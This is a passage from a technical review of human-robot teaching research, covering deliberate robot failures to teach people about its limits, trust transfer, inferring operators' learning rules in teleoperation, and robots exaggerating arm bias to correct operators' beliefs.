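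Nikolaidis and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of other tasks. For each task length, they generated 1,000 random payoff matrices and ran each one 100 times. The two planners tied when there was only one round. The row-by-row planner earned a higher average reward over a large range of lengths, but its lead shrank as tasks got longer still because the simulated people eventually learned the true payoffs with either planner. The simulated people were programmed to learn one row at a time, so the simulations measure how much reward a planner loses by assuming the wrong model of learning, but they can't show whether real people learn this way.

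### What sixty people did

The researchers recruited 60 people on a university campus and had each clear the table three times with one version of the robot. One planner assumed row-by-row learning, and the other assumed that one outcome could teach every row. After each round, the experimenter also asked some participants what they would do if the robot repeated its action, and entered into the program whether they had learned.

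The row-by-row planner earned 42% more than the other planner when the robot had to infer what people had learned, and 52% more when it received the answers. The overall difference between the planners was significant (F(1,56) = 18.58, p < 0.001).

Receiving the answers made no significant difference, which was likely given the payoff matrix. If a robot knows after the first round that the lesson has failed, it can idle twice for 4 points instead of carrying on with both bottles for an expected 3.6. Since the lesson fails only 10% of the time, the information is worth 0.04 points on average.

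Checking on learners can be much more useful when they have more to learn. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, tested people during a series of demonstrations of an AI system's behavior and picked later demonstrations to fit what each person seemed to believe. This reduced the gap between people's test answers and the best possible answers by 43% compared with a baseline method. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses a similar running estimate of the learner's beliefs. Demonstrations update the estimate with what the learner should have picked up, and tests update it with what the learner shows they know. The table-clearing planner makes the same distinction by separating rows it has played from rows where it has seen the right reply.

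Nikolaidis and colleagues also looked at individual rounds in the groups whose robot did not receive the answers. With the planner that assumed complete learning, the robot went for the near bottle in the first round and for both in the second. Six of the ten people did not empty the far bottle in that second round. Of the four who emptied it, two said only that they had enough time. So at most two may have worked out from the first accident that the robot would struggle with a full bottle when its arm was fully extended.

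With the row-by-row planner, three of the eleven people both emptied the bottle in the first round, before any failure, and said they had had time. In the second round 73% emptied it, compared with the 90% the model had assumed. By the third round everyone did.

The 73% may overstate how much people learned from the robot's failure. If the three people who emptied early did so again, then only five of the eight who had watched the robot fail had learned from it by the second round. That is about 63%, almost exactly the break-even value. Eight people are too few to be sure, but the hand-set α of 0.9 looks optimistic. Even an α of 0.73 cuts the advantage of failing over idling from about 1.6 points to 0.6.

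The experiment compared deliberate failure with a plan that scores worse than idling under the row-by-row model. It did not include an idle robot or one that always went for the near bottle. The results are therefore good evidence that assuming complete learning is a mistake in this task, but weaker evidence that failing on purpose is the best thing to do.

### How far one failure carries

Taken literally, the row-by-row rule is too strict. Picking up both bottles includes reaching for the near one, so a person who has seen the blue bin fall has every reason to move it when the robot goes for both. The model has them leave it where it is. In this task the error makes no difference to the score, because moving the bin without emptying the bottle also earns 0. (On a plain count of objects, two cups in a safe bin should earn 2, so the zero presumably means that a failed lift spoils the whole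 round.)

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) defines a "human generalization function", b(x | x′, f), as a person's belief about whether a system will get question x right after they have seen its response f(x′) to question x′. In terms of this function, row-by-row learning means that a person's belief about one of the robot's actions changes only when they see that action, while complete learning means that seeing any action can change their beliefs about all of them.

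People seem to fall somewhere between the two. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) had 32 people watch a household robot and, separately, a simulated self-driving car. They rated their trust in the robot for particular tasks before and after they saw it succeed or fail at two others. Their ratings changed most for tasks of the same kind, such as picking up a different object, and less, though still measurably, for tasks of another kind. In the household experiment, trust in a similar task ended up 0.28 points away from trust in the task people had just seen, on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.78 points for a task of another kind. Trust gained from a success also carried over more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones.

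One of the models that Soh and colleagues built from these results describes each task by a list of numbers, x, and gives the similarity of two tasks as

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′))

The matrix M weights the differences between the tasks. The similarity is 1 for identical tasks and approaches 0 for very different ones. It determines how much observing one task changes what the person expects of the other. Row-by-row learning corresponds to a similarity of 0 between any two actions, and complete learning to a similarity of 1 between all of them.

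*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) also found that people's estimates of a robot's capability transferred more between tasks with similar requirements, but the effect was small. The estimates differed by an average of 0.14 between similar tasks and 0.17 between less similar ones (p = 0.02).

Other evidence suggests that people generalize too much. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This seems to conflict with the behavior of the six people who didn't empty the bottle. Both findings could hold if people generalize an overall impression more easily than a specific remedy. Someone who sees a robot knock over a bin may well expect it to do badly with the other bottle without realizing that emptying the bottle would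 help.

For the table-clearing robot, a rough answer is enough. Let g be the chance that a person who sees only the near-bottle accident goes on to empty the far bottle. Starting with the near bottle is worth 4.6 + 4.4g, which is more than 7.56 only if g is above 0.67. In the experiment, g was at most 0.4. The row-by-row planner therefore chose the better of these two plans, although its model of people was too simple.

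### Making the failure understandable

The experimenter helped the participants learn from the failure by telling them that the robot had failed, relaying the software's message that the motors had exceeded their torque limits, and briefly explaining how torque depends on distance and force. Someone at home who sees an arm stop above a bottle has much less information. Their α is probably lower, and it would not have to be much lower for idling to become the better plan.

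Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed motions that show what a robot is trying to do and why it can't, since a plain failure often doesn't make either clear. When the hand can't move any further, their method keeps it in place and moves the rest of the arm the way the hand would have gone. If a cup is too heavy to lift, for example, the robot grips the cup and raises its elbow. It does this three times, faster on the way up than on the way back.

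A video study with 120 people compared these motions with repeating the failed action. The share who ranked the robot's true goal first was 60% with repetition and 95% with these motions. The average rank of the true cause of the failure improved from 3.0 to 2.0 among five possible causes. The method should suit the far bottle, but it can't express failures of perception, such as not knowing where the green bin is.

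If much of what people learn comes from the explanation, the robot might not need to fail at all. A planner that contains the payoff matrix already has the information needed for a warning such as "I can't lift that bottle when it's full", but the robot in this experiment had no action for giving one. Spoken commands worked well in the table-turning task.

In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what people want to know before they ask a general-purpose robot to do a new task. They gave 112 people recruited online different combinations of success rates and descriptions of likely failures, for the requested task or a similar one. Each type of information made people feel better able to judge the robot. Success rates had the larger effect, but people also valued the descriptions of failures. However,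 people who feel informed may still empty the wrong bottle, and neither this study nor the table-clearing experiment compared a warning with a deliberate failure.

### Costs outside the payoff matrix

The payoff matrix counts objects in bins and leaves out broken cups and what the person thinks of the robot afterwards. Even fairly small harms of this kind could change which strategy is best. With α at 0.9, the robot that always goes for both bottles fails about 1.1 times on average over three rounds, so idling is better if each failure does more harm than losing about 1.4 objects.

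Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal measured part of that harm in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026). In their experiment, 54 people each assembled six puzzles with a robot that failed during the second, fourth and sixth. For some participants, the robot failed the same way each time. For others, it failed in three different ways: it froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or didn't close its gripper. Trust and perceived intelligence fell in both groups, but less when the failure was always the same. Participants also rated robots that acknowledged the problem higher than robots that carried on as if nothing had happened.

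This is awkward for a robot with several limits to demonstrate, since row-by-row teaching requires a different failure for each one. It also suggests an easy improvement, having the robot signal the failure as it happens.

Which task the robot fails at may also matter. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought an AI system was less accurate after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones. If the same is true of robots, failing with a heavy bottle at full reach would lower people's opinion of a robot less than dropping a light one nearby. That would be a reason to demonstrate real limits rather than stage failures like those in Chen and colleagues' simulations.

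The model also leaves out forgetting. Once the robot has seen its partner reply correctly to a row, it assumes the partner will always know that row, and the proof that it should keep playing the row relies on this assumption. The assumption is harmless over three rounds in one session, but a partner who comes back after a month may have forgotten about the bottle, and the robot would still go straight for it.

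Finally, α is the same for every person and every row, and the planner never revises it. Nikolaidis and colleagues note that other groups of people may need a different value, and that some robot actions may be easier to learn from than others. They conjecture that their results would still hold with a separate α for each row, but someone would still have to find those values.

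## Inferring how people learn from their first attempts at teleoperation

The table-clearing game uses a learning rule that its designers chose, with α set by hand. Tian and colleagues instead fitted the rule itself to recordings of early attempts at teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot from a distance, here with hand gestures. Beginners make mistakes and correct them, so these recordings naturally contain examples of learning. But they contain only the arm's movements and the person's commands. The person's beliefs can't be recorded, so the method has to infer both the beliefs and the rule that changes them from the same actions.

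### The fitting problem

Tian and colleagues write the unknown rule as f_φ, where φ stands for all its adjustable numbers. Any choice of φ and of an initial belief θ(0) gives a prediction for a whole recording. The initial belief determines how likely each possible first action is. The rule then turns the first observation into a new belief, which determines how likely each second action is, and so on. Maximum-likelihood estimation picks the φ and θ(0) that make the recorded actions most probable:

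maximize Σ log P(u_H(t) | x(t), θ(t))

subject to θ(t+1) = f_φ(θ(0), x(0), …, x(t+1), u_H(0), …, u_H(t))

The sum runs over every time step of every recording. Suppose someone operating the lagging arm stops missing after five movements. Rules with very slow or instant learning both score badly, because the first still predicts a miss on the sixth movement and the second predicts no miss on the second movement.

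In general, nobody can solve this problem directly. To calculate how likely an action is, the program needs the person's policy, and finding it requires solving a planning problem. The program must work out which command is best from each position, counting later consequences, if the robot works according to θ. The planning problem changes whenever θ does, so 50 passes through 50 recordings of 100 steps each would require solving 250,000 planning problems. The method in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* avoided this by giving each player one fixed internal model.

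Finding φ is also difficult. A neural network has too many adjustable numbers for trial and error, so the search has to follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to φ raise the likelihood most. Computing the gradient requires knowing how the probability of an action would change if the belief were slightly different. The program therefore has to differentiate the solution of a planning problem, but most planning methods supply only the solution.

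### An operator simple enough to solve

Tian and colleagues replace the general planning problem with one that control engineers have known how to solve since the 1960s. They assume that the person expects the robot to respond linearly:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u_H(t)

A describes what the robot does without a command, and B describes how it responds to one. The model also assumes that the person expects no contribution from the robot's own planner. At each step, the person wants to keep a quadratic penalty small:

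xᵀQx + u_HᵀR·u_H

Q is the weight on being away from the target, and R is the weight on effort. (This Q is not the long-run value that the same letter stood for in the formula for noisily rational choice.)

With these two assumptions, the total future penalty from any position is xᵀPx, where the matrix P solves the discrete-time algebraic Riccati equation:

P = AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA + Q

The best command is then −Kx, where K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA. The feedback gain K sets how strongly the person responds to a given distance from the target.

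Noisily rational choice also becomes simple, because the value of a command is now a quadratic function of that command. Exponentiating this function gives a normal distribution over the person's commands, with mean −Kx and covariance (2R + 2BᵀPB)⁻¹. For each new belief, the program solves one Riccati equation and computes the probability of the recorded command.

θ enters these formulas in different places, depending on what the person is learning about:

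| What the person learns | θ | What the model holds fixed | Example in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's physics | A and B | Q and R | How strongly a spacecraft turns when its engines fire |
| A goal | The target position | A, B, Q and R | Which of three trays to put an object in |
| Preferences about movement | Q and R | A and B | Whether to approach a cup in a straight line or from above |

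For a simulated robot arm with a defective motor, θ consisted of four numbers, three for how strongly the arm responds in each direction and one for its lag. When θ is a goal, the computation is even easier, because K doesn't depend on the goal, so the program solves the Riccati equation only once.

### One arm on a line

Suppose an arm moves along a line, x is its distance from the target in centimetres, and A, Q and R all equal 1. The arm really moves 1 cm for each unit of command, so its control gain is 1. The person believes that the gain is b, which makes b the internal model. The Riccati equation reduces to

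b²P² = 1 + b²P

and the feedback gain to K = bP/(1 + b²P).

Someone who correctly believes that b is 1 has P = 1.618 and K = 0.618. From 10 cm away, this person gives a command of about 6.2 units on average. Someone who believes that b is 0.5 has P = 2.562 and K = 0.781, and gives a command of about 7.8 units. They push harder because they think the arm is sluggish and would otherwise leave more error in later steps. They expect the arm to move 3.9 cm but see it move 7.8 cm, and they can learn from the difference.

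In this example the formula can also be inverted to give b = 1/K − K, so an observed feedback gain of 0.69 indicates a belief of about 0.76. A single command is weak evidence, however, because commands vary randomly, with a standard deviation of about 0.44 for the person with the correct belief and 0.55 for the other. Their average commands differ by only 0.16 at 1 cm from the target but by 1.6 at 10 cm, so an observer can learn far more about beliefs from large movements than from small corrections near the target. Averaging a long series of small corrections does not solve this problem, because the belief may change after every movement.

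### Passing the error back to the rule

Suppose the current rule puts the person's belief about b at 0.5. The predicted command from 10 cm away is then 7.8, but the person gives 7. Near b = 0.5, raising the belief by 0.01 lowers the predicted command by about 0.04, so a higher belief would have fitted better. The program then changes φ so that the rule produces a somewhat higher belief at this point in the recording.

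For an arm on a line, the formula relating b and K is simple enough to differentiate by hand. With matrices there is usually no such formula, and a computer finds P numerically. Tian and colleagues took the derivative they needed from *Infinite-Horizon Differentiable Model Predictive Control* by East, Gallieri and colleagues (2020), who wanted to train controllers to imitate an expert. East and colleagues differentiated both sides of the Riccati equation and solved for the change in P that a small change in A, B, Q or R causes. For a state with n numbers, using their formula requires inverting an n² × n² matrix, which is 9 × 9 for an arm moving in three dimensions.

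*Automatic differentiation of Sylvester, Lyapunov, and algebraic Riccati equations* (2020) gives a shorter derivation. The change dP satisfies

ÃᵀdPÃ − dP + S = 0, with Ã = A − BK

where S collects the effects of changing A, B, Q and R while P stays the same. Finding P requires solving a nonlinear equation, but once P is known, its derivative takes only a linear one. In the example on a line with b = 0.5, P falls by about 0.039 when b rises by 0.01.

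The learning rule is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. At each time step it receives the arm's position, the person's command and the arm's next position, and outputs the next θ. A transformer can weight some earlier steps more than others, so it can represent a learner who reacts to every surprise, one who reacts only to large ones, or one whose learning slows with practice. It has no separate parameter for the learning rate, so finding out how fast the fitted learner learns means running the network on a series of observations and measuring how far the belief moves.

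### Recovering rules that the researchers already knew

Real people have no true θ to compare with the inferred one, so Tian and colleagues began with simulated operators whose learning rules they had written themselves. They used a lunar lander, which the operator tries to keep upright, and the robot arm with the defective motor. For each, they generated 50 demonstrations, starting the robot in a random state and adding random robot actions so that the simulated operators' beliefs would change in many directions.

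They tested gradient learners and threshold learners. The gradient learner's update is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η∇P(u(t) | x(t), θ(t))

where u is the executed command, including the robot's share, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The threshold learner makes this update only if the gradient is larger than a set amount.

For both learners and in both environments, the likelihood of the recorded actions rose over 50 passes through the data while the error in the inferred beliefs fell. The method needs a better fit to the actions to produce more accurate beliefs, because the program was never given the true beliefs.

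The test favored the method, though, because the simulated operators chose commands by the same noisily rational formula that the program used to interpret them, and the program was given their goals. The operators' learning rule is also a little odd for learning physics. A beginner presumably learns that an arm lags by seeing it stop short, but the rule, as Tian and colleagues write it, includes the executed command and not the position that the arm then reaches. If the robot adds nothing to the learner's command, the executed command is the learner's own, and nothing in the update moves the belief towards the true physics. So the tests are good evidence that the method can track a changing belief, but they don't show that the simulated learners resemble beginners.

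### A mistaken belief or a different preference

Suppose again that the arm's true gain is 1 and an operator's feedback gain is K = 0.781. The operator may believe, as assumed so far, that the arm's gain is 0.5, and push hard because they think the arm is sluggish. But an operator who knows the arm's gain is 1 would have the same feedback gain if they disliked being off target enough to put a weight of about 2.78 on error instead of 1.

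Their commands have the same average but different variances, about 0.30 for the person with the mistaken belief and 0.11 for the one with the weight of 2.78, so an observer with enough recordings could tell them apart. But K depends only on the ratio of the two weights. If the second person's weights are 1 on error and 0.36 on effort, K remains 0.781 and the variance becomes 0.30 as well. The two people then choose every command with the same probability at every distance, so no number of recordings can distinguish them if they are made while the people's beliefs don't change.

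A robot that misjudges what a person believes can make that belief less accurate while its own estimates show improvement. Suppose it is working with the person who knows the true gain is 1 but cares little about effort, and it wrongly infers that they believe the gain is 0.5. To correct this, it exaggerates and makes the arm respond with a gain of 1.5. If the person has a learning rate of 0.3, their belief moves from the correct value of 1 to 1.15. Their feedback gain then falls from 0.781 to 0.711, from which the robot infers that their belief has risen from 0.5 to 0.69, closer to the true value.

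This is a small case of a general problem in inferring what people want from what they do. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey methods for this from economics and machine learning in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For a decision problem with three states and two actions, they count 22 unknowns in the preferences, beliefs and patience behind a policy, but the policy itself contains only three free numbers. Economists often get round this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, but that doesn't help when studying mistaken beliefs.

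Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) were more pessimistic in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They allow for any way of turning preferences into actions, including bad ones. A person who steers a robot arm to a target may want it there and plan well. But the same actions fit someone who wants nothing and steers by reflex, or someone who wants the arm far from the target and always picks the worst command. Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule these out, because they are among the simplest. An observer therefore has to assume something about how people plan that observation alone can't establish. In Tian and colleagues' method, that assumption is the noisily rational formula.

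In practice, researchers make an assumption about either what people want or what they believe, so that they can infer the other. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis, where economists could estimate players' beliefs about where to serve because it is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win the game. Reddy, Dragan and Levine likewise used tasks with known rewards to infer what the players in their experiments believed, and found that inferring the right beliefs was usually too difficult without such tasks. They also recommend using more than one task, because with a single target, an internal model in which every command leads straight to the target explains whatever the player does. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also relies on tasks with known rewards, but proposes using them to learn to infer what people want directly from their behavior, without first fitting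 a model of how they behave.

When θ stands for physics, Tian and colleagues' method also treats the rewards as known, since Q and R are fixed. With real operators, this solves only part of the problem. An experimenter can mark the targets on a table, so that someone who points past one is presumably allowing for lag, not trying to make the arm stop further on. But the experimenter can't use instructions to fix how much effort people will put into accuracy. If a careful person and a casual one share the same correct belief about the arm, fitting a model with a single Q and R to both will produce different estimates of their beliefs.

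### What a change in behavior adds

The way a person's behavior changes as they learn provides information that a fixed policy does not. The table shows someone who starts with a belief of 0.5 and learns the true gain at a rate of 0.3.

| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback gain that an observer sees | 0.781 | 0.727 | 0.691 | 0.668 | 0.653 |
| Belief about the control gain, if both weights are 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
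| Weight on error, if the belief is correct and the weight on effort is 1 | 2.78 | 1.93 | 1.55 | 1.35 | 1.23 |

If the observer can assume that the person's preferences stay the same, the falling gain shows that the person's initial belief was incorrect, since with a correct belief and a constant weight the gain would stay at 0.781.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that people's choices can reveal much more about their preferences while they are still learning than after they have finished. In one of their examples, a person picks one of two actions and gets an apple or a banana. A person who knows the outcome is pure chance has no reason to favor either action, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. Someone who is still learning tends to repeat an action that happened to bring the fruit they like and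 to abandon one that didn't, which reveals their preference. In another simulation, four different sets of preferences led to exactly the same behavior in a person who had finished learning, but watching a fairly consistent learner for 500 rounds was enough to identify the right set almost with certainty.

They also tested what happens when the observer is wrong about how the person learns. In a small grid world with 25 possible sets of preferences, guessing gives the true set a probability of 4%. An observer who watched a learner but assumed the person had nothing left to learn did barely better, even after 181 rounds. An observer who allowed for learning but had one of its parameters wrong still gave the true set a probability of at least 20% over most of the range tested for a typical learner. So a rough model of learning seems much better than none, at least for simulated people who follow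 one of the standard algorithms.

As the last row of the table shows, if preferences can change too, the same series of responses also fits someone who knew the gain all along and gradually came to care less about accuracy. This is plausible, because many people start a new task very carefully and then relax. Beliefs should change only when the arm does something unexpected, whereas the effects of tiredness or boredom should depend little on what the arm does. Random robot actions, like those in Tian and colleagues' simulations, would therefore help to distinguish the two explanations. But when Tian and colleagues collected data from people, all 12 operators practised without any intervention from the robot.

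Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved limits on what an observer can infer from a learner in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. Suppose the observer knows only that the learner's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero. The observer can find the best action by copying the learner's latest choice, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much the learner values the other actions, however long the observer watches. If the learner is noisily rational and their estimates become accurate fast enough, counting how often they choose each action does recover those values. The noise is useful because the learner chooses better actions more often than worse ones, in a known proportion. This result depends on the learner being noisily rational, so the inferred values are only as good as that assumption.

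*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) infers what a learner wants and assumes that the learning rate is known and small. In their work on physics, Tian and colleagues instead assume that they know what the person wants and infer how the person learns. East and colleagues also learned only some of the quantities at a time when they used the Riccati derivative to train controllers, and noted that learning all of them at once is "challenging in general".

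### One rule for twelve people

A transformer has few built-in assumptions about how people learn, so it needs plenty of data. Tian and colleagues say their method is unsuitable where data are scarce, and that it may fail with people unlike those in the recordings. All 12 of their operators were aged 18 to 34 and had technical backgrounds.

They pooled the data from all 12 operators and describe the result as an average learner, which may not match any individual operator. Suppose half the operators remove 10% of their remaining error with each movement and the other half remove 50%. The group's average error falls by 30% on the first movement, 24% on the second and only 16% on the fourth. A rule fitted to the average would show learning that slows down, although everyone learns at a constant rate. A transformer can in principle do better, because its input includes the person's own earlier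 commands, from which it could infer whether the person learns quickly or slowly. But with only 12 people, the training data contain few examples of how people differ.

Biases in how people plan are harder to handle. Tian and colleagues give the example of myopia, in which a person plans only a short way ahead. The program can't represent such a bias, so the transformer adjusts θ to compensate. In the example on a line, a person who considers only the result of the next movement has a feedback gain of b/(1 + b²). If they know that the true gain is 1, their feedback gain is 0.5, and the standard formula gives their belief as 1.5.

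The program can even get the direction of learning wrong. When this short-sighted person's belief improves from 0.5 to 1, their response grows from 0.4 to 0.5, whereas a far-sighted person's would shrink. The formula converts responses of 0.4 and 0.5 into beliefs of 2.1 and 1.5. A program given the true gain of 1 would therefore infer that the person began by greatly overestimating it and is now lowering their estimate. A robot designed to speed up this apparent correction would make the arm seem less responsive than it is, which would hold back someone who was learning well.

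*Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming people are rational can make inferences about what they want worse than not observing them at all. It also found that biases are informative when the observer models them correctly, because different preferences lead a biased person to make different mistakes. For example, someone who knew the operator was short-sighted could infer from a response of 0.4 that b was 0.5, although a belief of 2 would also fit.

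The linear and quadratic assumptions also limit the method. They suit an arm reaching for a point on an open table. A driver's aims are harder to express this way, because a quadratic penalty grows smoothly with distance from a target and can't jump suddenly when the car hits another. Tian and colleagues say the method would need to be extended for self-driving cars.

### Tracking one person at a time

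More recent work on motor skills starts from a theory of how people learn and uses data to fit it to each person. In *Automated Curriculum Design for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning*, Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026) had people wear a hand exoskeleton that measured 20 finger joints and converted their movements into cursor motion. Participants do not know at first how their finger movements affect the cursor. The internal model is the person's estimate of that mapping, and the learning rule combines parts that adapt quickly with parts that adapt slowly, following earlier theories of motor control. The full mapping has 40 numbers, but the model needs only eight because fingers tend to move together in a few typical patterns.

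Kamboj and colleagues track each person's estimate with a particle filter. The filter keeps many guesses about what the person currently believes, simulates how the hand and cursor would move under each, and gives more weight to the guesses that match the recorded movements. A planner then plans several attempts ahead to choose the next of four targets, aiming to improve both the estimate and the person's performance. In a study with 36 people, this sped up learning by about 23% compared with targets in random order, and by about 17% compared with a simple rule that repeated whichever movement was going worst.

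The second comparison is more informative because the simple rule also adapted to each person but had no model of what they believed. The game also displayed a score for accuracy, straightness and time, which gave everyone a similar idea of what to aim for and made differences in preference less likely to be mistaken for differences in belief. The study can't show whether the eight numbers match anything in people's minds, because a wrong model might still pick useful targets.

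Other models differ in how much detail they give the hidden state. *Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (2026) reduces motor skill to a finite set of levels. A person moves between levels with probabilities that depend on the task and on small pushes from the device, and their performance gives noisy evidence of their current level. By contrast, in *IG-MCTS* (2025), a person and a robot explore a maze, and the person's belief is an entire map. A neural network takes the person's current map, the robot's path and the images it has sent, and predicts where the person will add or remove a wall. Since the current map is an input, the network doesn't have to infer it from the person's behavior, which is the hardest part of Tian and colleagues' problem.

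*AToM* (2025) studies people who share a space with a robot and gradually learn that it will avoid them, after which they walk more directly. It represents each person's beliefs about the robot with a game-theoretic model and updates the model's parameters after each observation with an unscented Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking hidden quantities in nonlinear systems. The model can therefore adapt to an individual without a large set of recordings. But a filter that only corrects its estimates tracks a change in the person after it has happened. To cause a change deliberately, a robot also needs to predict how its actions will affect the person's beliefs. Tian and colleagues used their fitted rule to make this prediction.

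## Teaching people to steer a robot arm, and changing what they want

Tian and colleagues fitted a learning rule to beginners' recordings, then used it to plan what a robot should do while a person steers it. Their planner solves the MDP over (x, θ) from the first section, using the fitted rule to compute each new belief. The robot can influence that belief only through its share of the blended command, u = 0.5·u_R + 0.5·u_H.

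For teaching, the robot's reward at each step is

r = −‖θ − θ*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖²

where θ* is the arm's true physics. The first term penalizes the squared error in the person's belief, and the second penalizes any change to the person's command. Because half of the blend is the person's own command, u − u_H is half the difference between u_R and u_H. A robot that copies the person exactly therefore incurs no penalty for intervening. One that sends a command of zero does, because it halves whatever the person asked for.

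In the simulated arm with a defective motor, the lag takes 0.15 units off every command towards the goal. To make the lag look twice as large, the robot has to reduce the executed command by another 0.15 units, which requires its own command to be 0.3 units below the person's. The penalty for this is 0.15², or 0.0225, per time step. The first term gives the robot the same penalty for each step in which the person believes there is no lag. Doubling the apparent lag for one step is therefore worthwhile if it reduces later penalties by more than 0.0225 in total.

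An exact solution isn't practical, because positions and beliefs are continuous and the fitted rule is a neural network. Tian and colleagues instead used Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. This takes far more attempts than real beginners could supply, so the robot practised on simulated people who learned by the fitted rule.

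A policy trained this way depends on the rule being accurate in situations that the robot creates. The 12 operators whose recordings Tian and colleagues used had practised without any intervention, so the planner had to extrapolate to predict how people would respond to an exaggerated lag. The MDP also treats θ as known, but with a real person the robot has only the network's estimate. Unlike the planners for table-turning and table-clearing, this planner gains nothing by testing what the person believes.

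### Simulated learners

Tian and colleagues first tried the planner on simulated people who were learning to keep a lunar lander upright or to steer the defective arm along a path. They compared it with three other robots: an "oracle" that planned with the simulated person's true learning rule, one that never intervened, and one that changed the person's commands at random.

The planner with the fitted rule corrected people's beliefs about as well as the oracle did, and significantly faster than the other two robots. This held for both gradient learners and threshold learners. The match with the oracle is the more informative result, because it means that errors in the fitted rule did the planner little harm. (The recordings for these simulations did include random robot actions, so the rule had less to extrapolate.)

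The comparison with no intervention is less convincing. Under their learning rule, the simulated people can't correct a mistaken belief unless the robot changes their commands, so without help they probably improved more slowly than real beginners would.

In three of the four combinations of task and learner, the robot stopped intervening without being told to. Once the person's belief was nearly correct, the first term of the reward was close to zero, and the penalty for further teaching would have exceeded the benefit. In the fourth combination, the threshold learner with the robot arm, the robot never stopped intervening.

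The reason is that threshold learners ignore small surprises, and surprises shrink as a belief improves. Take the person from the first section who ignores any miss under 2 cm and gets stuck at an estimate of 8.3 cm when the true lag is 10. To teach them anything more, the robot has to make the arm miss by at least 2 cm. With a learning rate of 0.3, the next three movements look like this:

| Person's estimate before the movement | Error that remains | Smallest lag that still teaches them | Exaggeration |
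|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 cm | 1.7 cm | 10.3 cm | 0.3 cm |
| 8.9 cm | 1.1 cm | 10.9 cm | 0.9 cm |
| 9.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 11.5 cm | 1.5 cm |

Each movement must be more exaggerated than the last to correct a smaller error. In this example, the robot could stop after the third movement, with the estimate at 10.1. With the simulated arm, the person had to learn four quantities, and the robot kept intervening because every remaining error still reduced its reward.

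### Ten people and two altered arms

For the user study, Tian and colleagues recruited another ten people, who steered a real robot arm by pointing with an index finger in front of a webcam. They moved the arm parallel to a tabletop, through four goals laid out in a diamond. They first did a round with the normal arm, and then software gave the arm a constant bias in one of two directions. Each person steered with one bias while the robot taught them and with the other while it left their commands unchanged. The order varied, and participants did another round with the normal arm in between so their expectations could reset. They made three attempts of about a minute in each condition.

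The teaching robot began by exaggerating the bias, which pushed the arm further off the path than the bias alone would have. After that, people's paths were closer to the diamond than those of untaught people at comparable times. In the one attempt that Tian and colleagues plot in detail, the person's commands and the executed ones point in clearly different directions at first and later nearly match. The executed commands remained an equal blend of the person's and the robot's throughout, and the robot reduced its intervention by making its own commands more like the person's.

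Tian and colleagues used the squared distance between each command and the best command under the arm's true physics as a proxy for people's beliefs about the arm. This distance was significantly smaller with teaching (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). It depends on the person's own command, so the robot could not improve the score by steering better. But the test averages over the whole session, and it is less clear whether the benefit changed between the first and second halves (p = 0.098). The result is therefore stronger evidence that teaching improved people's steering overall than that it helped them learn faster.

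Participants' ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.689), and neither did their ratings of how well they understood the arm (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that people spent too little time with each version to notice a difference. With only ten participants, the questionnaire could also have missed a moderate difference.

In a larger study of blended control, *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) had 50 people drive a simulated racetrack. At least one of them showed a similar mismatch. This person had trouble during practice and "didn't feel like I was better when doing it", but was sure afterwards that their steering had improved. If this is common, a robot that asks people whether its teaching is helping may get a misleading answer.

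Srivastava and colleagues also tested people after the help had ended, which the teleoperation study did not do. Their method compares how someone drives alone with how they drive when the computer supplies 80% of every command, and picks the skill that improves most with help. It has no learning rule. The driver then practises with full control of one input (steering, throttle or brake) while the computer supplies 80% of the other two. In later laps without assistance, people who practised this way were 29 seconds faster than at the start, compared with 11 seconds for people who practised alone.

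Some benefits of training can last much longer than a session. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) studied 20 novices who showed a robot how to handle objects. Ten of them first practised with visual guides for the path, grip and speed. Two months later, the trained group gave demonstrations without guides or a refresher. Robots that learned from these demonstrations still did better on new tasks than robots taught by the untrained group, by 24 percentage points when reaching around an obstacle and by 39 points on average when picking up fruit. Nobody knows whether a belief about an arm's bias would last as long. Tian and colleagues' participants went back to the normal arm within minutes.

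### Exaggeration without a model of the learner

The teleoperation study compared a robot that did nothing with one that planned using the fitted rule. It didn't test a robot that exaggerated the bias in a simple, fixed way, such as by doubling it for the first ten seconds. Such a robot might have taught people equally well without the recordings, the neural network or the planner, so the study doesn't show that the improvement depended on the learned model.

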